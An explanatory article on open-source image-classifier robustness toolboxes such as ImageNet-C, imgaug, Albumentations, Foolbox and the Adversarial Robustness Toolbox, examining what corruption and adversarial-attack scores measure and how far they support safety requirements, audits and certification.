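# Open-source perturbation toolboxes for image classifiers and their value as safety evidence

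## What a perturbation test measures and what a safety audit asks

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "car", "stop sign" or "tuberculosis". Perturbation toolboxes are software packages that test classifiers on altered images. They add noise, blur, fog or a change computed to mislead the classifier as much as possible, then report how often it still gives the right label. Researchers use them to compare models. Engineers who build vision systems for cars, factories or hospitals must show that a system is safe, and a robustness score from a toolbox looks like evidence of that. Its value as evidence depends on what the test measured and on the safety claim it has to support.

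### A photograph, a blur and a score

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) ran ResNet50, a widely used neural network, on a photograph of a car from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The network assigned the photograph to a category that counts as a car. After they applied defocus blur, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, it assigned the picture to a category that does not, although they judged that a person could easily recognise the car. Added noise and a change of contrast also led to misclassification, but frost, extra brightness and JPEG compression did not.

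One picture proves little, so a tester perturbs a whole test set and counts how many images the classifier gets right. Hu and colleagues sampled ImageNet pictures, blurred each by a random amount within a fixed range, and recorded how often ResNet50 sorted them correctly into "car" and "not car". It was right on 99.61% of the original images and 99.21% of the blurred ones. The second figure is the robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a stated perturbation.

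The loss of 0.4 points doubled the error rate, from 39 mistakes in 10,000 to 79. Both figures combine cars with everything else, so if cars are rare in the test set, the network could miss many of them and the score would barely change.

### Ordinary damage and worst-case damage

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input image, made to test whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. A corruption is a perturbation that imitates ordinary degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, and the tester chooses it without looking at the model. An adversarial perturbation is one that software finds by searching for a change that makes a particular model fail. The search usually has a perturbation budget, written ε, which limits how far the altered image can be from the original. For example, a budget might limit the change in each pixel value to 8 on the usual scale from 0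 to 255.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and P for the probability over images of the kind under test. Corruption robustness is an average over a set C of corruptions c, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

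average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all changes δ that fit within the budget:

minimum over ‖δ‖ < ε of P( f(x + δ) = y )

The second formula uses a single δ for all images. Attack software normally computes a separate δ for each image, which is a harder test for the model. The software searches for damaging changes and may miss some, so the robust accuracy it reports is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. The average depends on how often each change occurs in real use, which testers seldom know. Hu and colleagues gave all settings of a transformation equal weight, and acknowledged that heavy snow may matter less to cars in the tropics.

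The distance to the nearest adversarial example and the probability of error under natural disturbance cannot substitute for each other. An adversarial search looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. Natural disturbances are not chosen to cause errors, as Scher and Trügler (2022) pointed out in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. They fall around the original image according to some probability distribution, and the risk depends on how much of that distribution lies where the answer changes. One image may lie very close to a wrong answer, but only in a direction that sensor noise will almost never take. Another may lie a little farther from its nearest wrong answer but have wrong answers in nearly every direction. Adversarial distance ranks the second image as safer, yet under strong noise it can easily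 fail first. Scher and Trügler demonstrated this mismatch on small data sets and an airport fog forecast, not on photographs, because their sampling method works only for inputs with few dimensions.

The two kinds of robustness are related, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a network noticeably more robust to common perturbations. For a safety engineer, the choice of test depends mostly on whether the concern is someone who may want the system to fail, such as a person tampering with road signs, or natural conditions such as weather.

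### When the object disappears

Scoring a perturbed image against its old label assumes that the label is still right. A perturbation is label-preserving if it does not change the correct answer for the image. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, defines this condition formally and includes a way to probe it. As a control, the experimenters remove the part of the picture that holds the evidence. Support for the correct answer should then fall. If it does not, the model was relying on something other than that evidence.

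Suppose a tester adds fog so thick that 20 of 100 cars are no longer visible. A flawless classifier can recognise at most 80, and the tester counts the other 20 as failures. The tester marks a poor classifier correct on all 20 if it has learned to answer "car" for any grey road. The score no longer measures recognition, and it may rank the poor classifier above the flawless one.

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) covers two common ways to handle the labels of altered images, which are to have people label them or to keep the changes small and accept a little error in the labels. Hu and colleagues took a third approach and measured how much visible damage an image can take before people's accuracy drops significantly. They showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked whether it contained a car, using 1,000 pairs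 of original and altered images for each type of change and five viewers per image. On a scale of visible damage from 0 to 1, accuracy dropped significantly at 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for colour jitter.

The blurred car in the paper's opening example scores 0.985, just beyond the limit, so it is weaker evidence against ResNet50 than it first appears. The limits also don't carry over from one dataset to another. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, the limit for frost was 0.61.

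A safety audit also has to cover the images that a perturbation test excludes as unreadable. A car hidden by fog is still on the road. No classifier can be expected to recognize it, but the system around the classifier has to respond sensibly, such as by slowing down or alerting the driver. Robust accuracy on readable images does not measure whether the system does so.

### Requirements, audits and two kinds of certificate

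A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must do, under which conditions and how reliably, to keep a risk acceptable. The operating conditions are the conditions in which the system must work. Safety engineers call the written description of these conditions the operational design domain. An audit is an independent check of whether the evidence supports the claim that the system meets a requirement.

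In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) treat perturbation tests as one type of audit evidence, alongside logs, monitoring data and development records. They give the example of an auditor checking the claim that a classifier keeps a specified minimum accuracy under Gaussian noise at a stated severity. They warn that passing such a test does not establish robustness to every other kind of change. An assurance case gathers all the evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hu and colleagues hoped that their checks would one day supply evidence for assurance cases, but they did not build one.

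The word "certified" has a legal-administrative sense and a mathematical one. In the first sense, certification of a product is a formal decision by an authorised body that the product meets stated requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former world association of accreditation bodies, quotes the international standard's phrase for it, "third-party attestation". Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces a definition of attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. A test can inform that decision but is not the decision itself, and BSI, the British standards body, lists testing and certification as separate functions.

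Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a model's answer for an image stays the same within a stated perturbation budget. Scher and Trügler describe one common form, in which the prover draws a box around a test image in the space of all possible images and shows that the classification is the same everywhere inside it. At the time of their review, this worked only under strong restrictions on the perturbations. The guarantee does not establish that the answer is correct. It also does not cover images outside the box, and heavy fog or blur will usually move an image that far. Researchers developed the method for security, and *Position* (2025) concluded that even for that purpose it had a long way to go before wide deployment.

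Some proposals fall between the two senses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) certifies a statistical bound on the probability of failure over a specified range of inputs, and the bound does not apply outside that range. Such a bound could be more useful to a certifying body than a guarantee covering only a box of perturbations around one image, but the body would still have to decide whether the range and the permitted failure rate suit the product. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) counts robustness among the major issues in product certification and lists the choice of metrics as one of its open problems.

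### From requirement to claim

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone who calls a system robust should state the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". "Of what" means the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. A filter that picks safe videos for children should withhold a few harmless ones rather than let a harmful one through, while the owner of a shoplifting detector may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. The same blur could greatly increase one kind of error without affecting the other. For a braking system, the share of cars recognised would be a more useful measure than the combined accuracy on cars and non-cars in the ResNet50 run.

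"To what" means the changes the system has to withstand, which vary just as much. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical networks. One sorted tissue slides for kidney cancer, and its testers ran six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. The other checked chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and its testers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Neither test could replace the other. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness from high-risk systems but does not fill in either blank.

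Filling them in is the first in a series of steps that an auditor can follow. For example, a hypothetical requirement might be that a driver-assistance camera must still recognise cars when vibration has knocked its lens slightly out of focus.

| Link | In the example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Recognise a stated share of cars within a stated distance | The user, from an analysis of the risk |
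| Operating conditions | The defocus that the lens develops between services, with the light and weather on the route | The user |
| Perturbations | Blur at strengths that match the measured defocus | The toolbox supplies the blur, the user the match |
| Test images | Correctly labelled road scenes from that type of camera | The user |
| Result | Share of cars recognised at each strength | The toolbox |
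| Claim | The camera meets the requirement, within stated limits | The user; the auditor checks it |

A perturbation toolbox is designed to apply the change and compute the score. The link between conditions and perturbations is the hardest to inspect. Hu and colleagues approached it with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, from which they kept 954 of 1,470 entries. Of the 50 image transformations they found in two software libraries, 45 matched an entry. Such a match shows that defocus, for example, can be dangerous in general, but how much of it a given lens will develop has to be measured. The choice of perturbations matters as well as their strength. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of a robustness estimate varies a lot with the corruptions in the test, some of which largely duplicate each other.

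*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the procedure used by the French research programme Confiance.ai. Before choosing a tool, the engineer must have a requirement that states the maximum tolerable deviation at a given intensity of perturbation. The engineer then perturbs the test set, runs the model and compares the result with its normal behaviour. If the deviation slightly exceeds the limit, the engineer may lower the intensity until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find out how much perturbation the model tolerates, but the model still fails the original requirement, so an auditor should check that the final claim states the lower intensity.

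The claim must also specify whether it covers the model or the system around it, since the two can behave quite differently. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026), sensor noise applied directly to the main classifier cut one of its F1 scores, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, from 0.893 to 0.570. The full pipeline stayed stable when the noise was applied to the first stage's images, because the main classifier received separately prepared, clean images. Testing the classifier alone with a toolbox would have produced an alarming score, while testing the pipeline would have produced a reassuring one that holds only as long as the main classifier receives clean images.

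ImageNet-C, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, AI Verify, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, DeepCert and TestifAI are good cases to study because they are all open source, so an outsider can inspect what each does to an image. Together they span ordinary corruptions, adversarial attacks, a government-backed testing scheme and tests built around operating conditions, so they cover different parts of the chain.

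## ImageNet-C and the corruption libraries built on it

Most corruption tests of image classifiers go back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released with their 2019 paper. They applied 15 corruptions separately to ImageNet's held-out validation images, each at five severity levels, which gives 75 test conditions. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) reports 50,000 images per condition, so a full run means classifying 3.75 million images. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still calls ImageNet-C a standard benchmark. Several libraries let engineers apply the same corruptions to their own images.

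### Fifteen corruptions, five strengths

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
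| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Different lighting, local stretching, an enlarged low-resolution picture, lossy storage |

The program for two of these shows what a severity level consists of. YAMLE, a Python package, publishes a documented adaptation of the original code. For Gaussian noise, it rescales every pixel's red, green and blue values to run from 0 to 1, adds a separate random number n to each, and cuts off whatever falls outside that range:

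x′ = clip(x + n, 0, 1), where n is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

For images wider than 64 pixels, the standard deviation of the noise (σ) is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5. This is a range of about 20 to 97 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line through it. The weights follow a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the line, and the program rotates the line by a random angle of up to 45 degrees. From severity 1 to severity 5, the line grows from 21 to 41 pixels and the curve widens from σ = 3 to σ = 15 pixels, which blurs the image much more. Severities 2, 3 and 4 all use a 31-pixel line and differ only in the width of the curve.

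Many of the corruptions are partly random. Fog, for example, is a cloud pattern that differs from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. They added four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) so that developers could tune their models without using the 15 used for scoring.

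### Turning errors into a score

To score a classifier, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare its errors with those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Write E₁ to E₅ for the error rates at the five severity levels of one corruption. The corruption error, or CE, is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's error on the same corruption adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does.

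An example with invented error rates and only two corruptions shows how the score behaves:

| Error rate (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, AlexNet | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 250 | 100% |
| Brightness, model A | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 125 | 50% |
| Brightness, model B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 21 | 75 | 30% |
| Motion blur, AlexNet | 60 | 72 | 82 | 91 | 95 | 400 | 100% |
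| Motion blur, model A | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 85 | 320 | 80% |
| Motion blur, model B | 32 | 46 | 67 | 85 | 90 | 320 | 80% |

Model A has an mCE of 65% and model B an mCE of 55%. All of B's advantage comes from brightness. B's corruption error for motion blur is no better than A's, and B makes more mistakes than A when the blur is heavy. Someone choosing a classifier for a camera that shakes badly should prefer A, even though B has the lower mCE.

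The same thing happens with real models and plain averages. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes results for CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and TDA, which adapts such a model while it is in use. TDA raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.7% to 25.8%. But accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 13.0% to 9.6%, and a gain on pixelated images helped offset this.

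A corruption error is also easy to misread as an error rate, but it is a model's average error on a corruption divided by AlexNet's. In the original paper, ResNet50's corruption errors were 78% on snow and 77% on JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published AlexNet's average errors, 86.7% on snow and 60.7% on JPEG compression. Multiplying by these shows that ResNet50 misclassified about 68% of the snowy images and 47% of the compressed ones. A safety requirement would normally be written in terms of those rates, so an auditor should ask for them.

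A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images to compare how much accuracy each one loses. By this measure ResNet50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet, although its ordinary mCE was 76.7%. Calculated from the published figures, ResNet50's average error rose from 23.9% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones, and AlexNet's rose from 43.5% to about 79%. The losses are nearly equal, at 37 and 35 points. A network can therefore get a low relative score because it was inaccurate on clean images and had less accuracy to lose.

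ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark, measures how stable a classifier's top answer is when an image changes slightly. It consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames, in which a picture gradually slides, tilts, brightens or changes in some other way. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames between which the top answer changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture's scale changed. The measure ignores the correct label, so a classifier that calls a car a boat in every frame gets a perfect score. It could therefore supplement, but not replace, an accuracy test for a system that processes video.

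### Scores then and now

The original results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 100% for AlexNet, 76.7% for ResNet50 and 62.2% for the much larger ResNeXt-101. They attributed most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet to better general accuracy, because the relative scores had barely changed. Larger networks and networks that combine features from many layers did improve on both measures.

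Modern models do far better than ResNet50, which has an average error of 61%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for a large model that learned from unlabeled images, with a simple classifier trained on top. The average error is roughly 15% if that score is an mCE, or 19.6% if it is a plain error rate. The difference would matter to anyone comparing the score with a limit in a requirement.

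The other models in the same comparison show why corruption tests are worth running. SigLIP 2 made slightly fewer errors than DINOv3 on clean ImageNet pictures, 10.9% against 11.6%, but did worse on ImageNet-C, with a score of 30.0. EVA-CLIP had 12.1% clean errors and scored 33.0. In 2019, networks with similar clean accuracy had fairly similar corruption errors, so a buyer learned little from the benchmark beyond what clean accuracy already showed. Among these newer models, it reveals differences between classifiers with similar clean accuracy.

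### Libraries that reuse the corruptions

ImageNet-C contains images of dogs, teapots and other everyday things, so a maker of road cameras needs the corruption code more than the images. The imagecorruptions package, derived from the original repository, provides the corruptions through a single function, `corrupt()`, which takes an image and returns a corrupted version.

imgaug, a library for altering images during training, wraps that package and documents its outputs as identical to those of `corrupt()`. It adds batch processing, a fixed random seed for repeatable results and the option of drawing the severity at random between 1 and 5. The wrapped corruptions change only the picture and leave any attached data alone. This is harmless for noise. Elastic transformation, however, moves parts of the object, so an outline drawn on the original would no longer fit, and imgaug rejects batches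 that contain such outlines. Its documentation also notes that imagecorruptions is not available for every Python version that imgaug otherwise supports. That could be a nuisance for an auditor who has to repeat a test years later, so the test report should record the versions and licences of both packages.

Albumentations is a separate library with its own blur, noise and weather effects, whose strength the user sets directly instead of choosing a level from 1 to 5. PyPI, the Python package index, describes the current version as a tool for creating new training samples from existing data. The last release under the permissive MIT licence came out on 27 May 2025, development moved to a successor called AlbumentationsX in June, and the old repository became a read-only archive in July (Iglovikov, 2025, *AlbumentationsX*). According to the old project's notice, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it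 will receive no further bug fixes or compatibility updates.

Users in 2026 can therefore keep the free version, which is no longer updated, or switch to the maintained one, AlbumentationsX. It is available under the open-source AGPL licence or a paid commercial agreement. The AGPL version is free even for commercial use, but the licence can require a company to publish the source code of software it builds on the library. A firm that uses the library only for in-house testing may face little legal risk, though its lawyers should confirm that.

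None of the three packages scores a model. The user has to run the classifier, count the errors and calculate the corruption error or robust accuracy, and an auditor has to check these steps separately.

### The same name, different code

The header of YAMLE's version lists two changes from the original program, both of which affect the result. YAMLE's version accepts images of different sizes, and it no longer uses Wand, the image-processing library that the original relied on for motion blur.

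The strength of a severity level depends on the image size. Gaussian noise at severity 5 has σ = 0.38 for images wider than 64 pixels, 0.18 for images of exactly 64 pixels and 0.10 for images of 32 pixels or fewer. Severity 5 noise for the smallest of these sizes is therefore weaker than severity 2 noise for the largest. The gap is even wider for JPEG compression, where the mildest setting for large images compresses them more than the most severe setting for small ones. Scaling the strength this way is sensible because small images have less detail to lose, but "severity 3" means little unless the tester also states the image size.

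In the new motion blur, a comment in the code describes the line of weights as horizontal, but the code fills the middle column of the grid, which makes the line vertical. After the random rotation, the streaks run within 45 degrees of vertical, so a tester who wanted to imitate a camera panning sideways would get mostly up-and-down blur. The snow corruption calls the same function with a different range of angles, so its streaks run closer to horizontal.

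The old frosted glass code shuffled pixels one pair at a time, so later steps moved pixels that earlier steps had already displaced. YAMLE's faster version moves all the pixels at once, which produces a different image. YAMLE's frost corruption also stops with an error on any image wider than 64 pixels, so testers cannot run all 15 corruptions on ordinary photographs.

Research papers add further variation. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports an mCE over 19 corruptions, including the spare ones, though it lists only 18. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering a model's internal representation of images, also starts from 19 but drops severity 5. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* keeps the original 15 but groups brightness with digital corruptions instead of weather, which would change either group's average. An auditor who receives a score labelled "ImageNet-C"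 should ask for the list of corruptions and levels, the package version and the image size before comparing it with other scores.

### What a severity level leaves out

Severity levels have no physical unit. A noise level of σ = 0.18 is a fraction of the pixel range, while the noise in a real camera depends on the light, the exposure time and the sensor's settings. Motion blur length is set in pixels. A 41-pixel blur spans 18% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide image but about 1% of a 3,840-pixel-wide one, and YAMLE's code uses the same length for both. Matching a severity level to a particular camera requires measurements from that camera.

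The same severity level also varies widely in difficulty between corruptions. Averaged over the five levels, AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of the brightened images and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. SwordBench leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, which creates the same labelling problem as fog that completely covers a car. An average over all five levels mixes such images with perfectly readable ones.

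The corruption names can also suggest more coverage than the code provides. In YAMLE's version, the brightness corruption only brightens images, and the contrast corruption only reduces contrast. None of the 15 corruptions simply darkens the image. Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light but leaves the scene just as bright. A good mCE would therefore provide little evidence about how a classifier handles low light, one of the most obvious hazards for a camera that has to work at dusk.

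Five steps may also be too few to find the point at which a classifier starts to fail. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, studied this with pictures from an image generator. They trained small add-ons to the generator that gradually introduce snow, fog, a cartoon style or one of 11 other changes, and turned up each add-on step by step. For each image they defined the failure point as the lowest strength at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

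failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

Here X(s) is the image at strength s and c is its correct label. Across more than 40 classifiers, failures under snow accumulated gradually, while most failures under the cartoon style occurred around one strength. The ranking of models could also change with strength. When the generator made pictures look like paintings, a standard vision transformer did better than its rivals at low strength but worse at high strength. Dünkel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy at each strength instead of a single combined figure.

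Their study did not measure how much the five levels of ImageNet-C miss. It classifies simple corruptions of that kind as continuous because the underlying functions accept any strength. But the same concern applies to anyone who runs only the five standard settings. Suppose a classifier must recognise 90% of cars, and the camera's measured noise is σ = 0.22. The classifier passes at level 3 (σ = 0.18) with 95% and fails at level 4 (σ = 0.26) with 60%. Neither result shows whether it meets the requirement at 0.22, but the tester can find out by running the code at that value.

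Generated images have drawbacks too. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may change other things along with the snow, so some failures may have a different cause. They also filtered out images in which the object was no longer recognisable, but about 1% of such images remained in the finished set. For simple disturbances such as sensor noise, the old corruption code with finely spaced settings is easier to control.

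### Training for the test

Once a test is public, developers can train for it, deliberately or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions and to state clearly if they did. They allowed other kinds of augmentation, which means randomly altering training images so that the model learns to handle variety.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this rule leaves a gap. They trained networks on small images with various augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a picture did much better than the baseline. Such images look a lot like blurred ones, so the networks had in effect trained on the test corruption. Augmentations that changed only the colours did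 not help.

To find out how far such gains carry over, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that looked least like those in ImageNet-C to a neural network. They set the strengths so that a ResNet50 with standard training found both sets about equally hard. Then they tested networks trained with popular augmentation methods:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set | Gain over standard, ImageNet-C | Gain over standard, new set |
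|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, which combines many simple changes, kept more than half. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder. Some of the robustness from augmentation is therefore general, but how much cannot be determined from the ImageNet-C score alone. Even the best method in the table reduced the error on one new corruption, "inverse sparkles", only from 76.7% to 74.3%.

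Hendrycks and Dietterich cited experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that training against specific corruptions fails to generalise to unseen ones. An auditor should therefore ask for the full list of training augmentations. If the developer used imgaug or Albumentations to add noise to both the training and test images, a high score may mean only that the model was trained on that noise.

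Hendrycks and Dietterich had a good reason to fix the corruptions in advance. They wanted to prevent "moving goal posts" and selective reporting. If each laboratory chose its own, it could pick corruptions that its model withstands, and nobody could compare the results. A fixed set of image files also removes differences between versions of the code. Mintun and colleagues, who applied their corruptions in memory instead of loading saved images, warn that this choice alone can change results, especially for fine-grained noise.

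This is a strong argument for using ImageNet-C to compare models, and a manufacturer could reasonably use the benchmark to narrow ten candidate networks down to three. It is a weaker argument for using the score as safety evidence, because a safety requirement concerns one product in its own operating conditions, and being able to compare that product with other people's models does not help to meet the requirement. Mintun and colleagues propose splitting corruptions the way machine-learning researchers split data, using some for development and holding back a dissimilar set for the final test. An auditor could do the same by choosing a few relevant corruptions, such as glare for a road camera, and disclosing them only after the developer has finished training.

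## Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The corruptions in ImageNet-C are the same for every classifier. Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) compute the damage separately for each model under test. Both are free Python libraries, Foolbox from researchers in Tübingen and ART from IBM. Their attacks search for adversarial perturbations, and the standard form of the search is to find the change δ within a budget ε that raises the model's loss the most:

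maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss L is the number that training is designed to reduce. For many classifiers it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y, so it is high when the model is confidently wrong. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value.

### One gradient step, then many

No program can try every combination of pixel changes, so most attacks use the gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

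x′ = clip( x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), 0, 1 )

Here ∇L is the gradient, sign turns each of its entries into +1 or −1, and clip keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

FGSM assumes that the first direction stays right for the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( x₀ + project( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) − x₀ ), 0, 1 )

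If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection brings it back. For this kind of budget, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) defines the projection as simply clipping each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to +ε.

Take an invented picture of two pixels, both at 0.50, and a budget of 0.10. Write u and v for the changes to the first and second pixel. The classifier answers "car" as long as its margin is above zero, and the loss rises as the margin falls:

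margin = 0.12 − u + 0.2v − 8uv

| Attack | First pixel | Second pixel | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | Car |
| FGSM, one step of 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 | Car |
| PGD, first step of 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Car |
| PGD, second step | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | Car |
| PGD, third step | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.01 | Not car |
| PGD, fourth step | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.04 | Not car |

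At the start, brightening the first pixel or darkening the second lowers the margin, so both attacks start by making these changes. Once u reaches 0.05, the last term reverses the effect of the second pixel, and PGD starts to brighten it. In the third step, PGD would push the first pixel to 0.65, but the projection returns it to 0.60. FGSM misses the weakness because the margin in its chosen direction stays at or above 0.075 at any step size, so a tester who ran only FGSM would record this picture as safe.

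### The smallest change or a fixed budget

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, built their library around the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. They write ρ(x) for its size and define a model's robustness as the average over the test images:

ρ(x) = min d(x, x + δ) over all δ that change the answer

robustness = average of ρ(x) over x

The distance d can be the largest change to any pixel value, the number of values changed, or an average over the picture. If d is the largest change, ρ for the two-pixel picture is about 0.082, which the attacker reaches by brightening both pixels equally. Foolbox's version of FGSM therefore searches for the shortest step that works instead of taking a step of fixed length.

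The common alternative is robust accuracy at a fixed ε. The two-pixel picture counts as a success at ε = 0.05 and as a failure at ε = 0.10. The two measures can rank classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A's smallest perturbations on four pictures are 1, 1, 1 and 37 grey levels, and classifier B's are 9, 9, 10 and 12. Both average 10, but at an ε of 8 grey levels, A has a robust accuracy of 25% and B has 100%. Someone who knows how large a change an attacker can make should prefer the fixed ε, because one very robust picture can offset three fragile ones in the average.

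The size of that change is often unknown. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, object that benchmarks set their budgets arbitrarily. They measure the half-distortion, the amount of change that halves a model's original accuracy, as a root mean square over all pixel values in grey levels, so changing every value by one level gives a distortion of 1. A standard ResNet50 had a half-distortion of 0.10 when the attacker could compute gradients, equivalent to altering one pixel value in a hundred by one level, and 2.77 when the attacker could only query the model and see its answers. For a ResNet50 trained on adversarial examples, the figures were 2.56 and 9.88, but its accuracy on clean images was 60.8%, against 77.9% for the standard model.

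Plotting the full curve of accuracy against ε avoids the choice between the two measures. The example on PyPI's *Foolbox* page runs PGD at eight budgets from 0 to 1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The largest budgets are useful only for checking the attack. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, and if a model still scores well there, the attack isn't working.

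Foolbox's attacks also differ in the access they need. Gradient-based attacks need access to the network's internals, score-based attacks need its output probabilities, and decision-based attacks need only its final answer. An auditor who cannot obtain the model's weights can still use decision-based attacks such as the Boundary Attack. AI Verify, a government-backed testing toolkit, also uses a boundary attack. Maho and colleagues put the early Boundary Attack at around a million queries per image and some newer decision-based methods at under a thousand.

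The simplest functions may be the most useful to an engineer who is worried about poor image quality rather than attacks. The 2017 version of Foolbox can add noise, reduce contrast or apply Gaussian blur, and it searches for the smallest amount that changes the classifier's answer for each image. The engineer could compare the blur results with the blur measured on a real camera.

### What ART adds

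ART covers more types of attack than Foolbox. The Linux Foundation, which has hosted the project since IBM handed it over in July 2020, counted 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. Like Foolbox, ART has evasion attacks, which alter an image at test time. It also has poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data; extraction attacks, which copy a model by querying it; and inference attacks, which try to recover private information about the training data. Its evasion attacks include spatial transformations and an adversarial patch, a conspicuous printed pattern that could be stuck to a road sign.

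Nicolae and colleagues list four robustness metrics in version 1.0.0:

| Metric | What it measures | Limit as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical robustness | Average size, relative to the image, of the perturbations that a chosen attack needs | Too high if the attack misses smaller ones |
| Loss sensitivity | How steeply the loss changes around the test images | Local, and not a count of errors |
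| CLEVER | An estimate, from sampled gradients, of the distance within which no attack can succeed | An estimate without a guarantee |
| Clique method | A proven bound for ensembles of decision trees | Does not apply to neural networks |

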